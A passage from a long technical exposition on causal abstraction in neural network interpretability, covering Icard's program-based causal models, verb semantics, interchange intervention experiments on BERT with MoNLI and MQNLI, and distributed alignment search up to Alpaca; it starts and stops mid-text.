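With $A = 1$, they reduce to $B = 1 - C$, which has two solutions, one in which only Bea goes and one in which only Cam does. No other set of equations for these variables would make both sentences true. If every solution with $A = 1$ has $B = 1$ and $C = 1$, then fixing $B$ at 1 as well cannot change $C$ to 0. By this principle, called *composition*, "if $A$, then $B$ and $C$" implies "if $A$ and $B$, then $C$". Lewis's account also entails composition, but the program violates it.

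The example depends on an ambiguity about time. "Bea is going to help" is about the end of the episode in the first sentence and the beginning in the second. If we use separate variables for Bea at the start and Bea at the end, ordinary equations can make both sentences true. Icard and Duligur Ibeling, a Stanford computer scientist, acknowledged this a year later in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018), but argued that requiring a model to always spell out the times is too strict. That is a reasonable defence of programs as a convenient way to model how people talk, but it doesn't show that the world contains causal relations that equations can't describe.

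### What programs can express

Icard next asked which patterns of cause and effect a program can have. Under a definition he adapted from Woodward's work on causation, one variable is a *direct cause* of another if changing the first can change the second while we hold every other variable fixed. In the neighbours' program, Alf's trouble is a direct cause of both intentions but not of anyone's going. The program also contains a loop, in which Bea's going affects Cam's intention, which affects Cam's going, which affects Bea's intention, which affects Bea's going.

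For short programs like this one, we can find the direct causes by inspection, but Icard proved that no procedure can find them for every program. A search through all pairs of interventions will eventually reveal that one variable directly influences another if it does, but may never end if it doesn't. For example, if a program runs some calculation on $X_1$ and writes the result to $X_2$, then $X_1$ is a direct cause of $X_2$ unless the calculation gives the same result for every input, and no general method can decide whether it does.

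He also proved that programs can have a wide range of causal structures. For any set of arrows between variables that a computer could list one by one, even an infinite set, some program has exactly those direct causal relations.

Another result covers programs that make random choices. Icard's example is a race in which a tortoise starts at position 1 and moves one place per step. A hare starts at 0 and at each step has a one-in-four chance of jumping forward by between 1 and 7 places, with each distance equally likely. The program stops when the hare catches up. Suppose the hare jumps one place at the first step, stays put at the second and jumps three places at the third, where it meets the tortoise at position 4. To find out whether it would still have caught up by then without the first jump, we keep the random choices that produced this race, set the hare's position after the first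 step to 0 and run the program again. After the third step the hare is at 3 and the tortoise is at 4, so the hare would not have caught up. Catching up at the fourth step would take a new jump of at least two places, which has a probability of $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac67 = \tfrac{3}{14}$.

Programs like this one may run forever, so the probabilities of their results can add up to less than 1. Using a theorem from another of his papers, Icard showed that programs with random choices can produce exactly the distributions whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below as closely as we like.

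Programs are also useful when a sentence is about an unknown number of things. Suppose every student at an exam is prepared, meaning that each brought a pencil or there are enough for everyone who needs one. Another five students would also have been prepared if somebody makes sure that there are as many pencils as students, but probably not if there just happened to be enough this time. Icard wrote a program that loops over however many students there are. In it, learning that all are prepared makes it more likely that somebody is making sure there are enough pencils, and therefore more likely that five more students would have been prepared. A model with a fixed list of variables would need to assume a maximum number of students.

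Icard thought equations might often be more useful than programs for scientific explanation, and he did not claim that programs capture causation better. He thought the difference would not matter for most examples that semanticists had studied. His definition also covers noncausal dependencies, as in "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue". He saw this as an advantage in a theory of conditionals, since ordinary sentences mix causal and noncausal dependencies.

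### The logic of simulations

Two follow-up papers with Ibeling worked out which rules of reasoning about conditionals hold for programs. The 2018 paper gives sets of axioms and proves them complete, meaning that every principle that holds for all programs of a given type can be derived from the axioms for that type. Under the small basic set, anything made true by intervention is true at the end, and so is whatever follows logically from the results. Programs that make no random choices obey an extra axiom, and so do programs that always stop. Composition is not among the axioms for any of these types.

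The logic is so weak partly because a program can detect an intervention by trying to change a variable and checking whether the change took effect. If it didn't, the variable must be under outside control, and the program can then do something entirely different. Ibeling and Icard used this trick in their proof to build a program for any consistent list of conditionals, with a separate branch for each "if" part. In such a program, even holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway can alter the outcome.

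Ibeling and Icard used neural networks only as examples. They pointed out that networks that generate images fit their definition even when nobody understands how they work inside, because we can control the input and look at the output. When asked for a cityscape, such a network might produce a picture with clouds and a blue sky, but when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky, it might produce one without clouds, which would violate composition. Ibeling and Icard also noted that Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors had studied conditionals in neural networks as early as 1991 by "clamping" nodes, an operation much like an intervention.

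In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) identified the programs that behave like ordinary causal models. These programs write each variable only once and give every variable a value under any intervention. Their variables can be ordered in time so that none affects an earlier one. They also satisfy composition, meaning that holding a variable at the value it already has changes nothing, even when there are infinitely many variables. Ibeling and Icard proved that every such program has a matching system of computable equations, also ordered in time, that gives the same result under every computable intervention, and that every such system has a matching program. To get a variable's equation from the program, we hold all the other variables fixed, run the program and see what value it writes for that variable.

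The class excludes the neighbours' program, whose variables affect one another in a loop, but includes feedforward neural networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, and simple algorithms without such loops. A network and an algorithm can therefore both be causal models in the same sense, which the theory of abstraction requires in order to compare them.

### Making "the network runs this algorithm" testable

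The four-line algorithm in the 2020 paper by Geiger and colleagues stores the entailment relation between the two words that differ and then returns it, reversed if the sentences contain "not". The paper credits Icard with the insight that such an algorithm is a causal model, so we can describe the stored relation's role by how the output would change if the relation were different.

"The three children are not holding plants" entails "the three children are not holding flowers". "Plants" is broader than "flowers", so the stored relation between the two words is reverse entailment, which "not" reverses to forward entailment. If we intervene and set the stored relation to forward entailment, "not" reverses that too, and the answer changes from entailment to neutral.

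Other algorithms give the same answer for every pair of sentences. One checks for "not" first, swaps the two words if it finds it, and only then looks up their relation. For the children, it would look up how "flowers" relates to "plants", store forward entailment and return it unchanged. If we set the stored relation to forward entailment, the first algorithm's answer becomes neutral, while the second's remains entailment. As with the adding network, only interventions can show which of the two a network resembles.

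So if BERT runs the first algorithm, some internal state of BERT should affect its answers the way the stored relation affects the algorithm's. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues extended the idea to the much larger procedure that labels the sentence pairs in MQNLI. They described this procedure as "itself a causal model" of how the data arose.

The most original parts of Icard's paper played little role in this work. The algorithm for "not" has no loop and writes its one intermediate variable once, so by the 2019 theorem ordinary equations describe it equally well. The later papers relied only on his more basic point, that a program's steps support claims about what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

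### Causal models of "cause", "enable" and "prevent"

Members of the group also used causal models to explain what words mean. *A Semantics for Causing, Enabling, and Preventing Verbs Using Structural Causal Models* (Cao, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) covers nine English verbs in three families. Icard, the linguist Elisa Kreiss and the Stanford psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg were among the co-authors.

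They were not the first to try this. In 2009, Steven Sloman, Aron Barbey and Jared Hotaling proposed in *A causal model theory of the meaning of cause, enable, and prevent* that "A prevents B" describes a causal link in which A makes B less likely. The 2023 theory adds *agents*, who have mental states and choose actions, and defines what an agent can do. An agent can bring about an event only if some sequence of the agent's actions would lead to it. The three families then have these core meanings:

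| Verbs | Example | What the sentence entails |
|---|---|---|
| cause, get, make | The deer running across the street caused Josie to slam on the brakes. | The deer ran and Josie braked. Without the deer, she would have acted differently and not braked, but the same actions would still have stopped the car. |
| enable, let, allow | The ice freezing enabled Jin to skate on the lake. | The ice froze and Jin can skate there. Without the ice, Jin could not. |
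| prevent, stop, block | The storm warning prevented Juan from visiting his family. | There was a warning and Juan cannot visit. Without the warning, he could. |

Each entry in the last column combines facts about what happened with the results of interventions. Enabling and preventing, unlike causing, depend only on what the agent *could* do. The account therefore predicts, contrary to earlier theories, that we can say something enabled an event that never happened, or prevented an event that would not have happened anyway. It also predicts that absences can cause, enable and prevent, because a causal model represents "there was no fire" in the same way as "there was a fire". Some philosophers deny that absences can be causes.

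To test the predictions, Cao and colleagues made seven animated videos, each under ten seconds long. A farmer stands in a hallway with an apple at one end and a banana at the other. There may be a rock between him and the apple, and a wizard can place or remove it. They varied whether the rock was there at the start, whether the wizard acted and which fruit the farmer preferred. They recruited 80 native English speakers and excluded eight who failed attention checks. For every video, each participant judged whether sentences with four of the nine verbs were accurate or inaccurate. One such sentence was "The appearance of the rock prevented the farmer from reaching the apple".

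Almost nobody accepted the verbs in that family when the core meaning was false. But significant numbers of people accepted enabling verbs when the farmer never reached the apple, and preventing verbs when he preferred the banana and would not have gone for the apple anyway. They also accepted sentences about the rock's presence or absence when the wizard had done nothing. If "enable" entailed that the event happened, hardly anyone should have accepted it when the farmer went to the banana instead.

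The fit was much looser in the other direction, because participants often rejected a verb whose core meaning was true. This is compatible with the theory, in which a verb entails its core meaning but can mean more, but it means the theory doesn't predict when people will use the verb. Cao and colleagues suggest that some speakers may have stricter meanings for the verbs, or that people may read more into a sentence than it entails, for instance by assuming that an event described as enabled also took place. The definitions also give only yes-or-no answers, and they don't cover purely physical events, such as a wall stopping a ball, because they require an agent who can act.

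Outside Stanford, *Modelling linguistic causation* (Baglini and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2025) also uses structural equations to distinguish the verb "cause" from verbs that describe a change of state. In this account, whether a speaker can pick something out as the cause depends on whether it belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect.

The 2023 paper also returned to the question of levels of description. A participant who watches the wizard might have a detailed mental model, with a variable for the contents of each of the 25 cells in the hallway at every moment. Or they might have a model with only four variables: whether there is a rock, which way the farmer first walks, whether the wizard casts a spell, and which way the farmer walks afterwards. The verb definitions apply to both models. Cao and colleagues did not determine which kind of model people use or whether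 the choice affects their judgements, and they suggested using the theory of causal abstraction to study this.

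## What did the first experiments joining the two traditions find?

In 2020 Geiger, Richardson and Potts searched BERT for a state that plays the same role as the stored relation in their algorithm for "not". In 2021 Geiger and Potts, now with Hanson Lu and Icard, asked the same question about the much longer procedure behind MQNLI, using the theory of causal abstraction. Both early studies used small networks, and the version of BERT in the 2021 study has about 110 million weights.

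### One noun and the word "not"

For the 2020 study, Geiger, Richardson and Potts built Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a set of 2,678 sentence pairs. They made each pair by taking a sentence from SNLI and replacing one noun with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, a database that records such relations between English words. For example, one pair is "the three children are not holding plants" and "the three children are not holding flowers". Only some pairs contain "not", and each pair is labeled either entailment or neutral.

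After training on SNLI, BERT got 94.4% of the examples without "not" right but only 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT gave the opposite of the right answer on almost every example with "not". A network that ignored "not" would do the same. Such negations are rare in SNLI, so training on it did little to teach BERT to use the word.

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, meaning they continued its training, on a small number of MoNLI examples with "not". The best version got 94.5% of the negated test examples right and still scored 90.5% on SNLI. Two older networks, ESIM and DECOMP, also learned to handle "not", but their SNLI scores fell as their MoNLI scores rose.

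BERT's pretraining, in which it learns to fill in missing words in a large collection of text, seems to have mattered a great deal. BERT reached only 62.3% on the negated examples without pretraining or any training on SNLI, but 98.5% with pretraining and still no SNLI. Geiger, Richardson and Potts took this as a sign that BERT may learn which nouns are broader than others just from predicting words.

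### What a probe can find

The four-line algorithm that they compared with BERT is named INFER, and its single variable, the stored relation between the two nouns, is *lexrel*.

Researchers usually looked for such a variable in a network by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations at some location and predicts some property of the sentence. If it predicts well, the activations carry information about the property. But a probe with enough capacity can learn almost any labelling, so the Stanford researchers John Hewitt and Percy Liang had proposed in 2019 to train a second probe on random labels. A good probe should do well on the real labels and much worse on the random ones.

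At one location in BERT's third layer, the probe predicted the value of *lexrel* with 99% accuracy, compared with 72% for random labels. So the relation between the nouns is easy to decode from the activations there. This doesn't show whether BERT uses that information, because the researchers added the probe themselves and it plays no part in producing BERT's answer.

### Swapping states between inputs

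To find out what BERT uses, the researchers had to change its state and see what happened to its answer. This is easy in the algorithm, because anyone can set *lexrel* to forward entailment. In BERT, nobody knows which list of numbers would mean "forward entailment", so the researchers took the numbers from BERT itself. They ran it on an example in which the relation is forward entailment and recorded the state. Then they ran it on another example and replaced the state it had just computed with the recorded one.

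This is an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal state of a network with the state it had on a different input and then runs the rest of the network. The *base* is the input whose answer we observe, and the *source* is the input that supplies the state. Other researchers made similar interventions on language models in the same year.

Take the pair about plants and flowers as the base, and an invented pair without "not" as the source.

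| | First sentence | Second sentence | *lexrel* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | the three children are not holding plants | the three children are not holding flowers | reverse entailment | entailment |
| Source | the girl is holding a rose | the girl is holding a flower | forward entailment | entailment |
| Base, with *lexrel* from the source | as in the base | as in the base | forward entailment | neutral |

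Both examples have the answer "entailment", but the base with the source's relation has the answer "neutral", because "not" still reverses the relation. The answer would not change if BERT ignored the swapped state, or if the state held only the final answer, since the swap would then replace one "entailment" with another. Only a state that holds the relation before "not" reverses it should change the answer to "neutral".

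For a location $L$ in BERT, a base $i$ and a source $j$, the researchers tested whether

$$\text{BERT}_{L \leftarrow j}(i) = \text{INFER}_{\textit{lexrel} \leftarrow j}(i).$$

The left side is BERT's answer to $i$ when the state at $L$ comes from $j$, and the right side is INFER's answer to $i$ when the value of *lexrel* comes from $j$. They counted two examples as matching if the equation held with each one as the base in turn.

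### Millions of swaps

With 2,678 examples, testing every base with every source takes 2,678 × 2,678 swaps, or about 7 million, for a single location. BERT has 12 layers, each of which computes a vector for every word of the input. The researchers considered only the vectors for the two nouns and for a special marker at the start of the input, whose final vector supplies the answer. That left 36 locations and about 260 million swaps, more than they could run. They ran a random sample at each location, then ran all the swaps at the most promising one, the third-layer vector for the noun in the second sentence.

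BERT did not match INFER across the whole dataset, so the researchers looked for subsets where the match was perfect. They built a graph in which each example is a point, and a line joins two examples if swaps between them in both directions gave INFER's answer. They then searched for cliques, which are groups in which every two examples are joined. Finding the largest clique is a hard computational problem, so they used a quick method that starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the worst-connected examples. It found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. All 98 × 97 = 9,506 swaps between different examples in the largest clique succeeded.

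If BERT made no use of the location, no swap would change its answer. INFER also predicts no change when the base and the source have the same relation, so all the correctly labelled examples with forward entailment would match one another and form a huge, meaningless group. The researchers therefore accepted only groups in which at least one swap changed the answer, which ensures that both relations occur in the group. They may not occur equally often, and a group with few examples of one relation tests the location much more weakly than an even mixture would.

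To judge the sizes, Geiger, Richardson and Potts imagined that each pair of examples matches or fails by the toss of a coin. The expected number of groups of size $k$ is then

$$\binom{2678}{k} \times 2^{-k(k-1)/2},$$

which is less than $10^{-8}$ for every $k$ above 20. Groups of 98 and 63 are clearly not luck of that sort. But the comparison rules out only a network that answers at random after a swap, and a real network can fail to have the variable in much more orderly ways. It might, for instance, treat a few families of related words alike and have nothing that covers the vocabulary as a whole.

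The largest group gives some support to that possibility. Its noun pairs involve only 13 of the 69 narrower nouns in MoNLI, whereas random samples of 98 examples consistently included more than 30. The four groups together contain only 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset. The researchers pointed out that these figures are lower limits, because they fully tested only one location, their search could have missed larger groups, and BERT might store the relation across several vectors or in different places for different inputs.

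The same swaps also showed the problem with relying on probes. The researchers repeated every swap at the same noun in the eleventh layer.

| Layer | Probe accuracy, real relation | Probe accuracy, random labels | Groups in which every swap matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 72% | 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples |
| 11 | 100% | 71% | none |

The probe scored slightly higher on the eleventh layer, but BERT's answers gave no sign that the network was using the relation there. One plausible reason is that BERT has already passed the information to other vectors by that layer, so the copy left at the noun no longer affects anything.

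### The theory arrives in 2021

Geiger, Richardson and Potts described their method as "not yet formally grounded". They cited Icard's 2017 paper on programs, Pearl on causation, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Jack Copeland on what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. They did not cite Rubenstein and colleagues or Beckers and Halpern. Geiger had already lectured on causal abstraction that spring, and the three thanked Icard for discussion, but their paper did not include the theory of causal abstraction, which now gives the method its name. In a later post for the Stanford AI Lab, the group called this work "an early version of causal abstraction analysis".

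The theory entered with *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, in which Geiger and colleagues set out a method with three stages:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model.
2. Search for an alignment, a hypothesis about which part of the network stores which variable of the model.
3. Use interchange interventions to check that the network's parts have the same causal properties as their variables.

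Their example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S_1 = x + y$, keeps $z$ separately as $W$, and then adds the two. The alignment puts $S_1$ at location $L_1$ and $W$ at $L_2$. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, $S_1$ is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so putting the source's value into the base changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If replacing the network's base state at $L_1$ with its source state also gives 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

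One test is very little evidence, and this one is weaker evidence than it appears. The Stanford AI Lab post uses the same source but has (1, 3, 5) as the base instead, and the table shows why the choice of numbers matters.

| What the swapped location holds | Output with base (1, 2, 3) | Output with base (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 12 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 13 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 15 |
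| nothing that the network uses | 6 | 9 |

With the first base, each number in the source is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart, so swapping any two of them adds 6, and the result cannot tell us which partial sum the location holds. With the second base, every hypothesis in the table predicts a different output. This is why the method asks for agreement on all bases and sources. If $N_{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a)$ is the network's output for the base $a = (x, y, z)$ with the state at $L_1$ from the source $a' = (x', y', z')$, the requirement is

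$$N_{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = x' + y' + z \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } a'.$$

If the input is three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million base-source pairs. When all the pairs pass, and the matching swaps for $W$ and $L_2$ pass too, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. This is a proof because every case has been tested. Such a proof isn't feasible for English sentences because there are too many possible inputs.

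### Why constructive abstraction?

The 2021 paper uses constructive abstraction, one of the relations that Beckers and Halpern had defined, in which each variable corresponds to a separate group of neurons. A group can be a whole vector, and a match determines what that vector represents. For example, if the vector at $L_1$ plays the role of $S_1$, then the information it carries is the value of $x + y$.

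Geiger and colleagues had another reason to use constructive abstraction. In most networks, every neuron in one layer sends signals to every neuron in the next, but a readable algorithm has only a few connections. Constructive abstraction allows for this difference because one group of neurons can depend on another even when the corresponding variables in the algorithm do not.

As an invented example, let $L_1$ consist of two neurons that hold $x + y + z$ and $z$, let $L_2$ hold $z$ again, and let the output be the first neuron minus the second plus $L_2$. Both neurons at $L_1$ depend on $z$, although $S_1$ does not. For the base (1, 2, 3), they hold 6 and 3, and for the source (4, 5, 6), they hold 15 and 6. Swapping the source's values at $L_1$ into the base run gives an output of 15 − 6 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm requires. The rest of the network uses only the difference between the two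 neurons, which is always $x + y$, so a model that leaves out the connection from $z$ to $S_1$ is a faithful summary.

### A probe that is always right and a state that does nothing

The 2021 paper also turns the doubt about probes into a small worked case. Take a network whose three middle neurons compute

$$h_1 = x + y, \quad h_2 = x + y + z, \quad h_3 = z,$$

and whose output is just $h_2$. A probe finds $x + y$ at the first neuron and $z$ at the third without a single error, so a researcher who relied on probes might well conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. But neither neuron affects the output. For the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3. If we replace the first with its value for (4, 5, 6), they hold 9, 6 and 3, and the output is still 6, where the algorithm gives 12.

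Geiger and colleagues judged another family of methods more kindly. Attribution methods measure how much each part of a network contributes to its output. One of the best known, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $b$ and moves in a straight line to the actual input $h$, adding up the effect of tiny changes in one value along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(h) = (h_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + \alpha(h - b)\big)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha,$$

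where $F$ is the output as a function of the values $h$. A derivative is the limit of the change in output when we raise one value slightly and hold the others fixed, so each step is a small intervention. In the network above, with a baseline of zeros, the method gives the three neurons contributions of 0, 6 and 0. It correctly picks out the only neuron that matters. But the number 6 doesn't tell us whether that neuron stores a sum, a product or something else, and a list of contributions is not yet a test of any particular algorithm.

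In the Stanford AI Lab post, the group explains that it still used probes, along with attribution methods, to decide which alignments were worth testing, but relied on the swaps to judge whether those alignments were correct.

### Natural logic inside BERT

For a harder test, Geiger and colleagues returned to MQNLI, whose labels come from a procedure that works up the grammatical tree as natural logic does. They fine-tuned BERT on the hardest version of the dataset and compared the model with a word-by-word LSTM.

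| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.4% | 46.3% |
| BERT | 99.99% | 88.5% |

BERT, which has no tree in its design, scored between the plain aligned tree network from 2019 and that network's stronger version. Its general training was again essential, since a copy without it reached only about 49%. The LSTM fitted its training data almost perfectly but got fewer than half of the new pairs right.

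BERT may have succeeded because it had learned something like the tree-shaped procedure. That procedure has 14 intermediate results, which are the relations between the two sentences at each of the nine word positions and at five larger phrases. Geiger and colleagues tested this explanation in parts. They wrote simplified versions of the procedure, which keep part of its structure and merge the rest, and searched BERT for states that match.

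Two examples from the dataset show what such a test involves. Suppose the intermediate result is the relation between the two predicates, where a predicate is everything after the subject.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Relation between predicates | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | every silly professor sells not every book | every silly professor sells not every chair | independence | neutral |
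| Source | every baker eats no bread | no angry baker eats no bread | equivalence | contradiction |
| Base, with the relation from the source | as in the base | as in the base | equivalence | entailment |

If the base's two predicates were equivalent, its sentences would be too, because both begin with "every silly professor". The correct answer after the swap is therefore "entailment", which is not the answer to either original example. A network unaffected by the swapped state would still answer "neutral", and one that carried over the source's answer would give "contradiction". The prediction comes from semantics. Without a theory of how the relation between two predicates combines with the rest of the sentence, a researcher could see that swapping the states changed the answer but would not know what the new answer should be.

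MQNLI has far too many possible inputs to test every pair of base and source, so Geiger and colleagues ran their swaps on a million pairs. As in 2020, they then looked for the largest set of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agreed under every swap. By this test, BERT matched parts of the natural logic procedure and the LSTM did not. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "partially realizes" the causal structure of natural logic.

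### What can a match on a chosen subset show?

The researchers first searched for the location where the network and the algorithm agreed best, then chose these sets of inputs because the two agreed there. The claim is strongly supported for inputs within a set, since every swap between them succeeded, but the procedure can't predict which new inputs would belong to the set. A stronger test would fix the location and a description of the set first (say, all examples in which both subjects have an adjective), then try new inputs that fit the description.

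The size of the largest set is also hard to interpret as a measure of how well the algorithm fits, because scattered errors shrink it sharply. If nine out of ten pairs among 1,000 inputs matched, with the failures spread at random, the largest set without a failure would contain only about 70 inputs. If the network instead followed the algorithm perfectly on 500 inputs and never on the others, the largest set would contain 500, even though the network would agree with the algorithm far less often.

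The group later adopted a simpler measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Every failure counts against the hypothesis, and there is no need to search for a favourable subset. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, some networks in the group's 2022 work had perfect accuracy on ordinary test questions but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy. The 2021 study lacked this comparison because its LSTM had failed the task, so nobody would have expected to find the right procedure inside it. Looking inside a network is most valuable when the network passes the task by some other procedure.

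Both networks in the 2021 study were trained to predict the relation between every pair of matching phrases as well as between whole sentences. This makes it less surprising that BERT can represent the intermediate relations between phrases, but it does not explain why BERT would use them to reach the final answer. The LSTM had the same training and did not use them.

The weaknesses of these experiments led to two developments. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), an early version of the group's long theoretical paper, worked out the full theory of the interchange interventions used in the 2020 and 2021 studies. Also from 2023, methods that locate a variable by gradient descent, the kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks, replaced the exhaustive search through one vector after another.

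## How did neural networks force the theory of abstraction to change?

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 relied on constructive abstraction, which gives each variable of an algorithm its own neurons. But ordinary training does not make a network separate its variables this way. In 1986 the cognitive scientists Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart and James McClelland described distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If a network stores its variables like this, no division of its neurons into groups will separate them, and a researcher who tries only such divisions may wrongly conclude that the network lacks the algorithm's structure.

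### Two variables in the same two neurons

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. The inputs $p$ and $q$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two middle neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \quad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \quad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

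The answer is "true" if $O$ is above 0. This happens only when both inputs are 1, which makes $O$ 0.08. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so $(h_1, h_2)$ is $(p, q)$ rotated by 20°.

The algorithm stores $p$ as $V_1$ and $q$ as $V_2$, then returns "$V_1$ and $V_2$". The obvious alignment puts $V_1$ at the first neuron. With $p = 0$, $q = 1$ as the base and $p = 1$, $q = 1$ as the source, giving $V_1$ its source value makes the algorithm return "true". The same swap in the network combines the first neuron's source value, 0.60, with the second neuron's base value, 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The network therefore fails the test with this alignment, although it answers every ordinary input correctly.

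Now suppose we turn the activations back through 20° before making the swap:

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = p, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = q.$$

The base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Replacing the base's $y_1$ with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating this pair forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28 and an output of 0.08, which means "true", as the algorithm requires. With this change of axes, every swap succeeds. The network keeps $p$ and $q$ separate, each as a direction that runs across both neurons.

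### Distributed alignment search

In this example we know the angle. Distributed alignment search finds it by gradient descent. Researchers first choose a layer of the network, a variable $X$ of the algorithm and the number of coordinates that will hold $X$. They start with an arbitrary rotation $R$, a matrix that turns the layer's list of activations without changing any lengths or angles. Each coordinate of the rotated list is a weighted mixture of all the neurons. One round of training goes as follows:

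1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations, $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$.
2. Rotate both lists.
3. In the rotated base, replace the coordinates assigned to $X$ with those of the rotated source.
4. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the network's run on the base input, and let the rest of the network compute an answer.
5. Give $X$ its source value in the algorithm, and compare the two answers.
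6. Adjust $R$ slightly so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's.

Steps 2 to 4 replace the base activations with

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big((\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{m}) \odot R\,\mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{m} \odot R\,\mathbf{h}_s\big),$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ has a 1 for each coordinate assigned to $X$ and a 0 for every other, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This is a distributed interchange intervention. Training looks for the rotation that minimises

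$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{CE}\big(N_{R,\,s}(b),\; A_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big),$$

where $N_{R,s}(b)$ is the network's output after the swap and $A_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's. CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. The weights of the network never change, because the aim is to describe the network as it is. To align several variables at once, researchers give each its own set of rotated coordinates. Two variables can then share every neuron and still be separate.

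The method replaces a search through groups of neurons with a smooth adjustment, but researchers still have to supply the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) therefore classes it as a "what-then-where" method, one that starts with a hypothesis about what the network computes and then looks for where the network computes it.

### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried the method on nested equality, a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers until it solved the task perfectly on objects it had never seen, then tested how closely it matched each of three algorithms that also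 solve the task. The table gives each algorithm's best interchange intervention accuracy in any layer. Guessing would score about 50%.

| What the algorithm stores | Distributed alignment search | Best group of neurons found by exhaustive search | Neurons closest to the learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| whether the first pair matches | 99% | 64% | 60% |
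| the identity of the first object | 55% | 54% | 48% |

The perfect score came from the first hidden layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight rotated coordinates for each variable. Two coordinates per variable were enough for 97%. The scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of three runs and the researchers measured them on the same swaps they used to fit the rotations. But the gap between 100% and 60% is too large to be explained by this inflation, and the last row shows that the method doesn't confirm every hypothesis.

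Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates for "the first pair matches" held the two objects instead, leaving later layers to compare them. They trained a second rotation inside those coordinates to find the first object, and it scored at most 51%, about the same as guessing. At that point, the network seems to have kept only the result of the comparison.

The same check gave the opposite result for language. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MoNLI, the sentence pairs with one changed noun, until it made no mistakes. They then looked for two variables in the vector for the special marker at the start of the input: whether the sentences contain "not", and whether the first noun entails the second. In the ninth layer, with 256 of the 768 rotated coordinates for each variable, every swap gave the right answer. The closest alignment with individual neurons scored 51%. (The paper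 also prints scores for the exhaustive search on BERT, but all nine are identical to those for the small network, so they are probably a copying mistake.)

But the coordinates for the entailment relation split almost perfectly into one part for the first noun and another for the second, with scores of 97% to 98%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT was storing a "data structure" of two words, although it had appeared to store a relation. The algorithm for "not" passed every test at that layer, but its central variable was a summary of two more detailed ones. This bears on the claim that networks carry out the steps of natural logic.

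### Scaling up to Alpaca

To use the method, researchers have to guess how many coordinates a variable needs. With 1,024 activations, they would in principle have to train a rotation for every number from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the number itself something to learn. They gave each variable a lower and an upper boundary, $b_1$ and $b_2$, in the list of rotated coordinates. Coordinate $k$ takes a share $m_k$ of its value from the source and the rest from the base, where

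$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - k}{\beta}\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the share is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. Gradient descent can move the boundaries because the edges are soft. The researchers gradually reduce $\beta$ during training, which sharpens the edges until each coordinate comes entirely from either the source or the base.

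Wu and colleagues applied this version, Boundless DAS, to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights trained to follow instructions. At each word, a layer of Alpaca has 4,096 activations, so the rotation has about 16.8 million entries. The task was to say "yes" if a price falls between two limits and "no" otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right without extra training. They compared four algorithms that solve the task perfectly.

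| Algorithm | What it stores | Best interchange intervention accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Left and right boundary | whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | the middle of the range | 70% | about 60% |
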